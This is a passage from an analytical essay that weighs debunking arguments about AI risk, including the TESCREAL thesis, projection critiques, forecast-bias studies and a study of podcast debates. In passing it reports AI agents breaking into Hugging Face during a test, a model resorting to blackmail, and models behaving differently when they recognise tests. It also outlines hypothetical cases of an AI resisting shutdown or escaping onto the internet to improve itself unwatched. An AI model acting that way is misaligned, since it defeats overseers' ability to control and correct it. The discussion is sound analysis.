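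Sankar's claim that AI is filling the gap left by God avoids that difficulty, because it blames the loss of religion. He made it in a 2025 interview, quoted in The Blaze's *'Don't be evil' may be dead, but 'don't be Frankenstein' is alive* (2026), where he added that religious people were the most sceptical. Researchers could test this by comparing the fears of religious and secular people who know equally much about AI. But even a large difference wouldn't show which group was mistaken. Secular people might be exaggerating the danger to fill a gap in their lives, or religious people might be underestimating it because they trust God not to let humanity perish.

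Sankar also argued against the prediction itself in that interview. According to La Razón's *Shyam Sankar, CTO de Palantir, dice que el pánico por la IA*, he granted that the models keep improving but asked why anyone should expect a sudden chasm in which people become house cats. That is a good question whether or not the pessimists are religious.

The critic also needs evidence that something other than the first-order arguments persuades people, since a religious temperament, like Joel's church, may only have made them curious. A critic could check whether pessimists feared AI before they heard any argument, whether they accept weak arguments for doom as readily as strong ones, and how they respond when an argument fails. Landau-Taylor describes a case of this last kind, in which fears about industry moved from pollution to warming once pollution was largely solved, and takes it as a sign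 of a deeper conviction that industry ought to end the world. But some of the people involved may have been responding to new climate research, so a critic would have to follow individuals and see whether the same ones moved from fear to fear without becoming less certain.

MIRI opened its own position to this kind of check by ending its reply with five propositions and saying that giving up any one of them would make it much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. One is that a system can become more powerful without becoming more benevolent, and another is that self-improvement could double a system's abilities in closer to weeks than years. If researchers refuted one of the five and MIRI remained exactly as worried as before, the critic would have strong evidence that its worry had never depended on the arguments.

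Some pessimists give reasons that depend on recent systems. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team in 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to the Free Press Journal, he left because he sees a serious risk that current systems aren't aligned well enough to improve themselves safely. Nobody could have held that belief in the early 2000s, and it should change if later systems turn out to be better aligned. People's stated reasons aren't always their real ones, but a critic who says Engels is repeating an old prophecy has to explain why he refers to evidence that the prophets didn't have.

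## Tracing beliefs about AI to ideologies and personalities

Comparisons with religion mostly rely on resemblance. Some critics have instead traced how beliefs about AI passed from one group to another through particular people, institutions and donors. Others have explained the beliefs by the character of the people who hold them. A critic has to show whether an influence shaped someone's goals, their forecasts or both.

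### The TESCREAL thesis

*The TESCREAL bundle*, which Gebru and Torres published in First Monday in 2024, is the best-known account of this kind. TESCREAL stands for seven movements, and the table follows Globaia's digest of the paper.

| Movement | Central idea | People and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 |
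| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, helped by free markets | Max More co-founded the Extropy Institute in 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will overtake us and transform history | Ray Kurzweil expects this in 2045 |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman successors should spread through space and re-engineer the universe | Ben Goertzel published *A Cosmist Manifesto* in 2010 |
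| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation show how to do the most good | William MacAskill co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2011 |
| Longtermism | Shaping the far future matters more than nearly anything happening today | Bostrom, MacAskill and Toby Ord developed it at Oxford in the late 2010s |

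Gebru and Torres needed the acronym because the same people were involved in several of the movements, as Torres explains in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, took part in the Extropian movement and helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Yudkowsky was also an Extropian. Funding connects the movements to AI companies. Gebru points out that the billionaires Peter Thiel and Elon Musk funded DeepMind, and that Sam Bankman-Fried, then a famous effective altruist, was a major early funder of Anthropic.

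The movements also share ideas, above all a hope for posthuman life in space and a preoccupation with intelligence, which Gebru and Torres trace to eugenics. Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Early eugenicists tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children, and Torres argues that transhumanists pursue a similar goal through technology. In one of the paper's examples, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a system for scoring people. According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate would have lost points for having an IQ of 100.

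This is good evidence that the movements influenced one another and the founders of some AI companies. But the thesis is mainly about what those founders want. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at most intellectual work, became a dominant goal in the field. In a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, Torres likewise asks what motivates the race to build AGI.

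According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society republished, engineers can test the safety of a system with a specific use, but nobody can properly test something as undefined as AGI. This argument is about AGI itself. If it is right, it is a reason to worry about AGI, and many pessimists would agree with it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) also oppose AGI as the field's guiding goal, for a reason that doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. They argue that talk of AGI has produced controversy instead of shared aims.

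The thesis is much less useful for judging how likely a catastrophe is. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres (2023) divides the bundle into two camps, accelerationists and doomers, who want much the same future and differ mainly over the probability that AGI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky is a doomer. Andreessen is an accelerationist whose Twitter profile, Torres notes, once described him as a "TESCREAList". A shared ideology can't explain why the two men disagree about the danger, though it could explain why both expect AGI to change everything, and a critic might reasonably question that expectation.

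Some writers use the thesis against the warnings anyway. In *The End of the World As We (Don’t) Know It*, Wallens (2026) names TESCREAL as one of the most common belief systems behind insiders' talk of extinction. She also asks why companies that expect extinction don't shut down their systems, and how a machine would kill everyone. The first question tests whether the companies are sincere, but the second is about the risk itself, and pessimists have to answer it whatever their ideology.

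Gebru acknowledges that two of the most eminent pessimists, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came from outside the bundle. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, and wonders whether scientists want to feel important. Bengio has said that ChatGPT made him reconsider. Both explanations could be true, and if Tegmark gave him arguments, being persuaded by them in conversation is no more suspicious than being persuaded by them in a lecture.

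### Replies to Gebru and Torres

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They agree with some of the criticisms, but object that the TESCREAL label makes a varied set of philosophies look like a plot by Silicon Valley elites and ignores the progressive wing of each. They discussed the acronym's faults again in the Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025).

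The charge of conspiracy theory goes too far, because a researcher can document shared offices and donors without assuming that anyone plotted. The point about progressive wings is stronger. If socialists and libertarians can both be transhumanists, a critic can't infer someone's politics from their transhumanism, let alone their reasons for fearing AI.

The writer Ozy Brennan asks in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative. It probably helps predict whether someone has thought about AGI, but it is a poor predictor of whether they would sign a petition to stop it.

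*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same method to the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism to twentieth-century debates about determinism and postmillennialism, the Christian belief that Christ will return after a long golden age. Gebru and Torres may have got their vocabulary from these debates, but that wouldn't change the fact that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were Extropians.

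Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, note that a research community can have objectionable origins and still develop in a valuable direction, or the reverse. They add that even critics of the bundle are uncertain how many AI developers endorse it. Borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John Rawls, they separate the concept of AI safety from particular conceptions of it. The concept is a general aim that people with very different outlooks can share, including those who reject a conception that gives AGI a special place in human history.

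### Pinker, Chiang and Hanson on projection

Other critics attribute the fear to the pessimists' own personalities. Such a diagnosis usually contains a claim about AI, because calling a fear a projection implies that AI won't have the projected trait. We can restate that claim without mentioning the people who fear AI, then look for evidence for or against it. If no claim about AI is left, the diagnosis is only about the pessimists' psychology.

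The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), wrote that stories of an AI takeover project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that despots exist because natural selection gave humans a drive to dominate, and that a machine could be highly intelligent without that drive.

Pinker's claim can be restated as the claim that intelligence does not imply a drive for power, and pessimists agree with that. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. But Bostrom adds that systems with very different final goals would share some intermediate goals, such as to keep running and to gather resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people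 switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were likewise pursuing a goal in a test, and a wish to rule isn't needed to explain what they did.

The dispute is therefore about how strongly such reasons would affect real systems. A robot that gives up after ten minutes, or cares more about obeying its owner than about coffee, has little reason to resist. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker also argued that engineers able to build such a powerful machine would test it before putting it in charge, and that such a clever machine wouldn't badly misunderstand its instructions. Pessimists reply that it might understand what people wanted but not care, and might behave well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Researchers can investigate the second possibility by comparing how AI systems behave when they appear to know they are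 being tested and when they don't.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang gives a different explanation in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He starts with Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and destroys civilization to cover the earth with strawberry fields. Chiang accepts that the fear is probably genuine. He thinks technologists imagine a machine that will stop at nothing because their own companies pursue growth that way. He finds it odd that a machine could outwit humanity yet never step back to consider whether its plan was a good idea, as most adults can. He calls this ability insight and says corporations lack it.

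Chiang's causal premise is incomplete, since people outside Silicon Valley had the same worry long before. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Chiang's claim about AI itself is that a machine with human-level understanding would have insight and use it to moderate what it does. Pessimists answer that a system has to judge its plan by some standard, and that if the standard is the number of strawberries, it will approve of a plan to maximize them however long it reflects. Chiang's comparison of AI to corporations gives them some support, because corporations are full of people who can step back and, by his account, pursue growth regardless. If companies like that build AI, they may well train it to behave as they do.

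Hanson argues in *Most AI Fear Is Future Fear* (2023), on his blog Overcoming Bias, that people who fear AI mainly fear a future that has changed beyond their control. Values have always shifted over time, and he regards AI systems as a kind of descendant, so he thinks handing power to them would be much like one human generation handing it to the next.

Pessimists point out that children inherit human bodies and needs and learn much of their parents' culture, while an AI might have goals that no human has ever had. They add that new generations don't usually kill the old ones. Hanson expects a more gradual change, and has long doubted that a single system could suddenly outgrow all the others. Evidence about the speed of AI progress bears on this disagreement. But two people who agreed about the speed could still disagree about whether a world run by AI would be good, which is a question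 of values.

### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) says that more technology can solve any material problem, and lists "existential risk" among the ideas of its enemies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the manifesto's claim that deaths are "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but someone stopped it from being built. The paper treats this claim as an example of longtermist ethics, which justifies sacrifices now for an uncertain future. The longtermist label fits poorly because Andreessen's examples include car crashes and pandemics, which kill people today. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) treats AI executives' optimism as a doctrine that technology drives history, improves society and solves problems better than anything else.

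Even if these critics are right about the ideology, AI might save many lives. The claim that slowing AI down would cause more deaths than it prevented can be assessed without reference to Andreessen. About 60 million people die each year. On the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all these deaths, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a million deaths a year, the threshold falls to 0.0125 points. These figures don't count future generations.

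Andreessen could accept the arithmetic and reply that a delay wouldn't make AI safer, or that AI poses almost no danger to begin with. He took the second view in *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he wrote that AI is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Pinker makes a similar claim, and pessimists can again answer that the coffee robot needs a goal but doesn't need to be alive.

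Enthusiasm for technology doesn't determine a person's estimate of the risk either. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded to the manifesto with *My techno-optimism* (2023). He shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks AI differs from other inventions, and he put the probability of doom at around 10%.

Pessimists also diagnose their opponents. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) sort sceptical arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved" and hope to reveal the sceptics' motivations. This way of sorting assumes, as Lewis's Bulver did, that the arguments are mistaken. But the paper also gives answers that readers can judge. For example, some sceptics say that superintelligence is too far away to worry about, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety methods may take even longer to develop.

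### If the founders held objectionable values

Ronald Fisher, who developed much of modern statistics, was a committed eugenicist. He also disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer while consulting for the tobacco industry. Statisticians still use his methods, which anyone can check, but reject his conclusions about smoking. A founder's objectionable values may therefore discredit some of his claims but not others.

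Bostrom is a harder case because many of his claims are forecasts. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* discusses a 1990s email in which he asserted that Black people are less intelligent than white people. He apologised in 2023 and repudiated the email. If attitudes of this kind influenced the movements he helped to found, they could have affected which questions people asked, which evidence they collected or what they concluded from it, and each forecast would need to be assessed separately.

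Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that humanity's abilities will decline because less intelligent people have more children. Prejudice about intelligence could distort both the evidence for this forecast and the conclusion, so the word of someone who holds that prejudice isn't a good reason to accept the forecast. Bostrom thought the process was too slow to matter much.

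The forecast of an intelligence explosion is less vulnerable to debunking. *Whose Safety?* (2026), drawing on Gebru and Torres, says the TESCREAL bundle of ideologies relies on early eugenicists' conceptions of IQ. If someone expects an explosion because they think of intelligence as a single quantity that can rise without limit, their forecast should lose credibility if that idea is discredited. We can test how much the forecast depends on the idea by dropping the word "intelligence" and asking whether AI could do the work of AI researchers. The answer depends on how well AI systems do particular jobs. Showing that they would then surpass people at everything else would take a further argument.

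The argument about the coffee robot doesn't depend on any premise about human groups or whose lives matter, so Bostrom's email doesn't weaken it for a reader who can follow the reasoning. A reader who accepts the argument only because Bostrom does should ask whether the email is a sign of careless reasoning in general, and could check his other work to find out.

Values can also enter a forecast through its definitions. Torres notes that Bostrom first defined existential risk in transhumanist terms. On that definition, a future in which people survive but can never become posthuman counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability of existential catastrophe, with 8% for extinction and 12% for such futures. A reader who completely trusts the forecaster's judgement but has no wish for humanity to become posthuman should put the danger at 8%, because she is asking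 about a different event.

A uniform community can skew the evidence too. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that researchers on AI catastrophe come from a narrow range of backgrounds and overlook social questions. If so, their forecasts of how governments, courts and unions would respond to dangerous AI deserve less trust than their work on how AI systems behave. The complaint doesn't show whether the researchers expect too much of those institutions or too little.

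We should treat Andreessen the same way. One of the "patron saints" in his manifesto is the Italian poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who co-wrote the Fascist manifesto of 1919. That is a good reason to look closely at what Andreessen counts as progress and who would suffer for it, but it doesn't affect how many people a drug designed by AI would cure.

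## What forecast records and surveys show the opinions respond to

If a motive produced someone's belief about AI, the belief should show traces of that motive and change little when the evidence changes. Researchers can check for both signs. They have properly tested one debunking explanation of AI forecasts this way, and the results counted against it.

### The Maes-Garreau point

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to escape death by copying their minds into machines. They expected this to become possible soon after the singularity, the moment when AI surpasses human beings. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this copying would be possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case. *The Maes-Garreau Point*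 (Kelly 2007) retells the story and adds that the journalist Joel Garreau had noticed the same hope.

Unlike most debunking arguments about AI, this one has two clear premises. The causal premise is that the wish to escape death determines the date a researcher predicts. The epistemic premise is that a researcher's year of birth has nothing to do with when engineers will build the machine. The argument is about people who look forward to AI, but it would also matter for pessimists who use their dates.

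The evidence was thin, because Maes didn't write up her talk or keep her data. Kelly gathered more predictions and found that half of them placed the singularity within the predictor's lifetime, assuming that everyone lives to 100. He defined the "Maes-Garreau point" as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. He proposed a law that favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall before that point.

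Kelly's law is much weaker than what Maes reported, because it requires only that the predicted date fall within the predictor's lifetime. A thirty-year-old who expects the singularity in 25 years satisfies it with decades to spare, so the fear of dying too early doesn't explain why he chose that date. Kelly also suggests a cause unrelated to wishes, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so place the events they can imagine within their lifetime.

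In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the stronger version using a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, assembled by the Singularity Institute (now MIRI). Of these, 95 included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. For 55 predictions, they could also estimate when the predictor would die, and they calculated the number of years between that date and the predicted arrival of AI. A difference of zero would mean that the predictor expected AI at the end of his life.

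The difference was within five years of zero for only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%). If the differences were spread evenly over the thirty years on each side of zero, about nine would fall in that range by chance.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checks the claim in another way, using a later version of the same database. If people predicted that AI would arrive at the end of their lives, a sixty-year-old would expect to wait about thirty years less than a thirty-year-old, and age would correlate strongly and negatively with expected waiting time. The actual correlation was -0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03% of the variation in waiting times. Because the two tests used largely the same predictions, the second doesn't independently confirm the first. The original database dates from 2012, so neither test covers forecasts by people who have used today's language models.

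Kelly's weaker law may still be true. An early post about the database, *AI timeline predictions are we getting better*, guessed that most of the predictors expected AI some time before they died. But this is poor evidence of wishful thinking, because nearly all the people who forecast that AI will kill everyone by 2030 also expect it within their lifetimes, and they don't want it to happen.

Maes could also have been right about her colleagues. AI Impacts points out that the hope of escaping death should affect predictions about copying minds more than predictions about human-level AI, which wouldn't by itself save anyone from dying. It suggests testing for wishful thinking more generally by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society also expect it sooner.

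### Always twenty years away

Career interest is another possible influence on predicted dates. A researcher who says AI will arrive in about twenty years makes their work sound important, and will probably have retired before anyone can show they were wrong. Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions, or 34%, gave a date between 16 and 25 years away. They considered this weak evidence that experts prefer such dates. Non-experts' predictions had much the same pattern, as did 15 predictions that had already failed, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that expertise helped.

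The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that the database didn't record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person made their prediction. The label "expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who relied on intuition and amateurs who relied on experts. Some people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. According to Grace, Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. The error doesn't affect their test of life expectancy, which didn't use that column.

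Armstrong also sorted the predictions by type of forecaster. Among researchers who work specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. This pattern could be evidence of bias, because AGI researchers have the most to gain from the belief that AGI is close. It could also arise because people who already think AGI is close have more reason to work on it. With only one prediction from each person, we can't tell whether the belief or the work came first.

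Repeated predictions from the same person would be more informative. If someone said in 1990 that AI was twenty years away and said the same in 2010, they apparently thought two decades of research had brought it no closer. That could be an honest response to disappointing progress, but if it happened several times, it would look more like a habit.

### Forecasts that move in both directions

Some forecasters now revise their predicted dates for AI milestones often enough for outsiders to see what prompts the changes. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, updates its estimates of when AI will reach various levels of ability. Metaculus, a forecasting website, combines the predictions of its users. Both moved their expected dates later at some points in 2025 and 2026 and earlier at others.

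Revisions in both directions are some evidence against the view that a motive fixes the dates. A prophet whose deadline passes usually has to postpone the end, so his revisions all go the same way. Forecasters who follow the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they should already have made the change. Someone who has postponed the arrival of AI five times in a row should therefore consider adding a few years to their current estimate.

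The Metaculus figures are harder to interpret because the group of forecasters changes. If optimistic newcomers join, the combined forecast can move even though no individual has changed their mind.

When superintelligence will arrive is also a separate question from how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, and a 40% chance that it will kill everyone if it does. Her estimate of the risk of extinction by 2030 is then 20%. After a year of slow progress, she lowers the chance of arrival by 2030 to 25%, which reduces her estimate of the risk to 10%. But she still thinks superintelligence would have a 40% chance of killing everyone, and she may still expect it later in the century.

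Her revision shows that her view of the speed of progress responds to evidence. A critic who thinks she got her 40% estimate from effective altruism can accept this without changing his mind. To answer him, she would need to show what has changed that estimate or what would change it. The same applies to an optimist who used to expect superintelligence in 2060, now expects it in 2035, and has always considered it harmless. His change of date doesn't explain why he thinks it is harmless.

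### The charge that pessimism is unfalsifiable

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the best-known pessimists don't respond to evidence at all. Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. The book argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will acquire preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. It compares training to natural selection, arguing that it would have been hard to predict that evolution would produce creatures who enjoy ice cream.

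Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about how training works should make predictions about existing systems, because nobody can test it in time if it only makes predictions about future superintelligences. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easy it would be to make such capable models behave in a friendly way, and then claimed that each new finding fit what they had always said.

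They call this method theology, by which they mean long chains of abstract reasoning about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, supported by parables instead of observations. They wouldn't call belief in a flat earth theological, because it is a mistaken conclusion from things people can see. This charge is more serious than one based on robes and remote compounds, because it concerns how the pessimists treat evidence.

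In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list examples of current AI systems behaving badly, including a model that resorted to blackmail and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". They say the theory that AIs have alien drives predicts such behaviour, while the theory that AI is easy to make nice doesn't. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and antisemitism are human vices. If so, the examples count against the view that AI is easy to make nice, but they don't favour alien drives over human ones.

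AI systems behave well most of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies trained the systems until they produced friendly answers. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning would apply to a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring them too. The comparison is not quite fair, because we know from other sources that people rarely poison their colleagues, whereas the two sides disagree about how often a trained AI would have hostile goals.

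The argument about training is only an undercutting defeater, so Yudkowsky and Soares need other support to show that AI systems are hostile, chiefly the comparison with evolution. Barnett and colleagues attack that comparison. Natural selection can only change genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every connection in an artificial network. They think training is more like a child's upbringing. Someone raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. This is a first-order argument, and it could be right even if Yudkowsky and Soares were perfectly open to evidence.

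The essay's title calls the pessimists' stories unfalsifiable, but the essay also says that their theory would most naturally predict that people would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, it is testable and has done badly so far. The complaint would then be that its supporters refuse to admit it, and readers can only check that by comparing what the supporters wrote before and after the results came in.

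One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, which republished the essay, replied that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, so their absence today is no surprise. The reader added that when researchers do produce the dangerous behaviour in experiments, critics dismiss the experiments as artificial. The reply is fair, but if current systems are too weak for their good behaviour to be evidence against the theory, their bad behaviour isn't strong evidence for it either.

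Another reader thought alien preferences were irrelevant, because a single human with superintelligence and ordinary selfish wishes would also be dangerous. This argument defends the fear of superintelligence but gives up the claim that Barnett and colleagues had criticised.

MIRI had partly answered the charge in advance with the five propositions it based its view on in 2017. Some of them, such as the claim that self-improvement could be very fast, may become testable before anyone builds a superintelligence.

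Optimists such as Barnett and colleagues expect AI to pass through many intermediate stages in which companies notice and correct faults, as they did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, two of OpenAI's language models. This view is also hard to refute if every new fault counts as another opportunity to learn. A fair test would be whether serious faults return in more capable models after companies have announced that they fixed them.

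### What the incidents of 2026 changed

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast have said about AI. Among other comparisons, it contrasts Andreessen, who said that arguments for extinction risk from AI lack testable hypotheses, with Yudkowsky, who described a fairly specific sequence of events. Yudkowsky said that a sufficiently intelligent AI that finds flaws in computer security will use them to reach the internet instead of asking people to copy it, because asking is slow and might alert them. He said it will then improve itself where nobody is watching until it can kill everyone. Some events of 2026 bear on these predictions.

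The incidents with AI agents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July, resemble the beginning of that sequence. Pessimists previously had to rely on thought experiments such as the coffee robot. Sceptics can no longer say that such behaviour exists only in stories, or that the arguments have no observable consequences.

But the incidents didn't settle the main disagreement. No AI system has gone on to improve itself beyond human control, and a break-in during a test doesn't show that a later system would want to kill people or be impossible to stop. Poor security, which some sceptics blame, would also explain the incidents. People also discovered the break-in and could respond to it, as Barnett and colleagues expect to happen in the intermediate stages.

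Both sides could reasonably stay close to their earlier views, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that if the pessimists are right about how AI systems pursue goals, the chance of at least one such break-in by the end of 2026 was 60%. If the sceptics are right that the only problems are careless security and imitation of hackers, the chance was 40%. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so someone who started with a 10% probability that the pessimists were right should move to about 14%.

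On these numbers, a sceptic who stays sceptical after the incident isn't necessarily stubborn. But if he had given such a break-in only a 1% chance beforehand, the ratio would be 60, and he would have to explain why he hadn't changed his mind. A pessimist who had been certain of a break-in every month since 2023 would also have to explain why he still held his view.

### What opponents disagree about

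Critics who attribute beliefs about AI to ideology often assume the dispute is really about values. Koçak and colleagues analysed 491 of the 493 episodes released from April 2018 to March 2026 to find where opposing arguments diverge.

Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and broke each argument into a conclusion and its premises. Two models worked separately, and a third compared their results and made the final decision. The models sorted the premises into five types: claims about what is true now, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They also added premises that the argument required but the guest had left unstated.

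The interviews contained 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models compared the optimistic conclusions with the pessimistic ones in pairs, leaving out pairs from the same guest. In 82% of the 9,182 remaining pairs, no one could consistently hold both conclusions. For those pairs, the models searched for premises that contradicted each other, then checked whether each contradiction would disappear if the two guests settled a different one. They labelled the contradictions that wouldn't disappear as root disagreements.

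Guests make some types of claim more often than others, so Koçak and colleagues compared each type's share of the root disagreements with its share of all premises.

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.0% |

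About two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, far more than the number of such premises would suggest, and fewer than expected were about values. Each of the 193 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions appears in many pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this, and the differences for causes, forecasts, facts and values were all larger than chance would easily explain.

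Their comparison of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and an optimist, with the pessimist Roman Yampolskiy illustrates the result. Both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could defeat rogue ones, and whether people's past success in finding countermeasures to new technologies is any guide when the first failure could cause extinction.

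The method can detect disagreements about values. In the debate about AI companions, value judgements made up about 30% of the root disagreements. For example, one guest argued that a chatbot makes people less lonely, and another said he preferred real human contact, a preference that measuring loneliness could not refute.

This evidence has limitations. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains of reasoning and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check the later comparison of opponents. In the interviews, 42.5% of the value judgements were unstated, so the models had to infer them. One interviewer also chose the guests, and he often asks about science and technology.

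Koçak and colleagues studied the reasons that guests gave in public, and they say that they make no claim about why the guests gave them. For a debunking argument, this is the study's most important limit. Someone who believes that AI is safe because his fortune depends on it usually won't give that as his reason. He will talk about causes and forecasts, and those are what the study will record. A debunker can therefore accept every figure in the table without giving up the argument.

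Most of the disagreements the two sides report in the study are about how AI systems behave and how quickly they will improve. This counts against the idea that evidence is irrelevant because the two sides merely want different things. If researchers settled those questions and the guests kept disagreeing as before, the debunker would have much better grounds for suspicion.

On the podcast, the odds that a conclusion about AI was pessimistic were about 47% higher after the release of ChatGPT than before, across all the topics that guests discussed. The comparison doesn't follow the same guests, so the increase might mean that guests were responding to a new technology or that the podcast invited more worried people.

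### How often guests used debunking arguments

Koçak and colleagues also catalogued the causal stories that guests told to support their conclusions about existential risk, 38 for the optimists and 32 for the pessimists. Debunking arguments were rare in both lists.

Three of the optimists' 38 stories are about why people fear AI. Two guests said that a century of films and books about robots had led the public to expect a takeover. One said that prominent men in science are used to being the cleverest people around and feel that AI threatens their status. Another compared talk of doom to a new religion, saying that its supporters make up a mechanism when asked for one.

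Six pessimistic guests said that complacency or denial delays work on safety. This category combines two explanations. Some people may be complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet, a mistake about evidence that doesn't require a motive. Others, according to the same catalogue entry, avoid the subject or censor themselves because they find the risks unsettling. The catalogue doesn't show how many of the six gave the second explanation, so fewer than six may have used a debunking argument in the strict sense.

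Guests in a long interview have time to explain their views about AI, which may be one reason they said so little about their opponents' psychology. The interviews also end in March 2026, six months before Coxon resigned and the religious and marketing explanations became so prominent. The counts therefore don't measure how common these arguments are in newspapers or on social media.

### When opponents spent months together

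In an earlier adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts who disagreed about AI risk. According to Koçak and colleagues, small groups spent months in structured discussion and reached little agreement. The project also found that most of the disagreement came from different views about causes and forecasts rather than different moral values.

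This partly answers the worry about unstated values, because people who talk for months have many opportunities to discover that they want different things. But the lack of agreement is hard to interpret. We would expect it if people on one or both sides had beliefs that no argument could change, but also if reasonable people disagreed about events decades away and learned little during the discussion about which side is right. The participants met before the incidents of 2026, so their failure to agree doesn't show how they would respond to those incidents.

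### What experts know and what they want

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, offers an explanation of optimism that doesn't involve money. He surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Their answers formed two clusters: AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation.

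Many of the respondents didn't know the terms pessimists use. Only 21% said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to Bostrom's point that agents with different final goals would tend to share intermediate ones, as the coffee robot illustrates. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to consider catastrophic risks overstated. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

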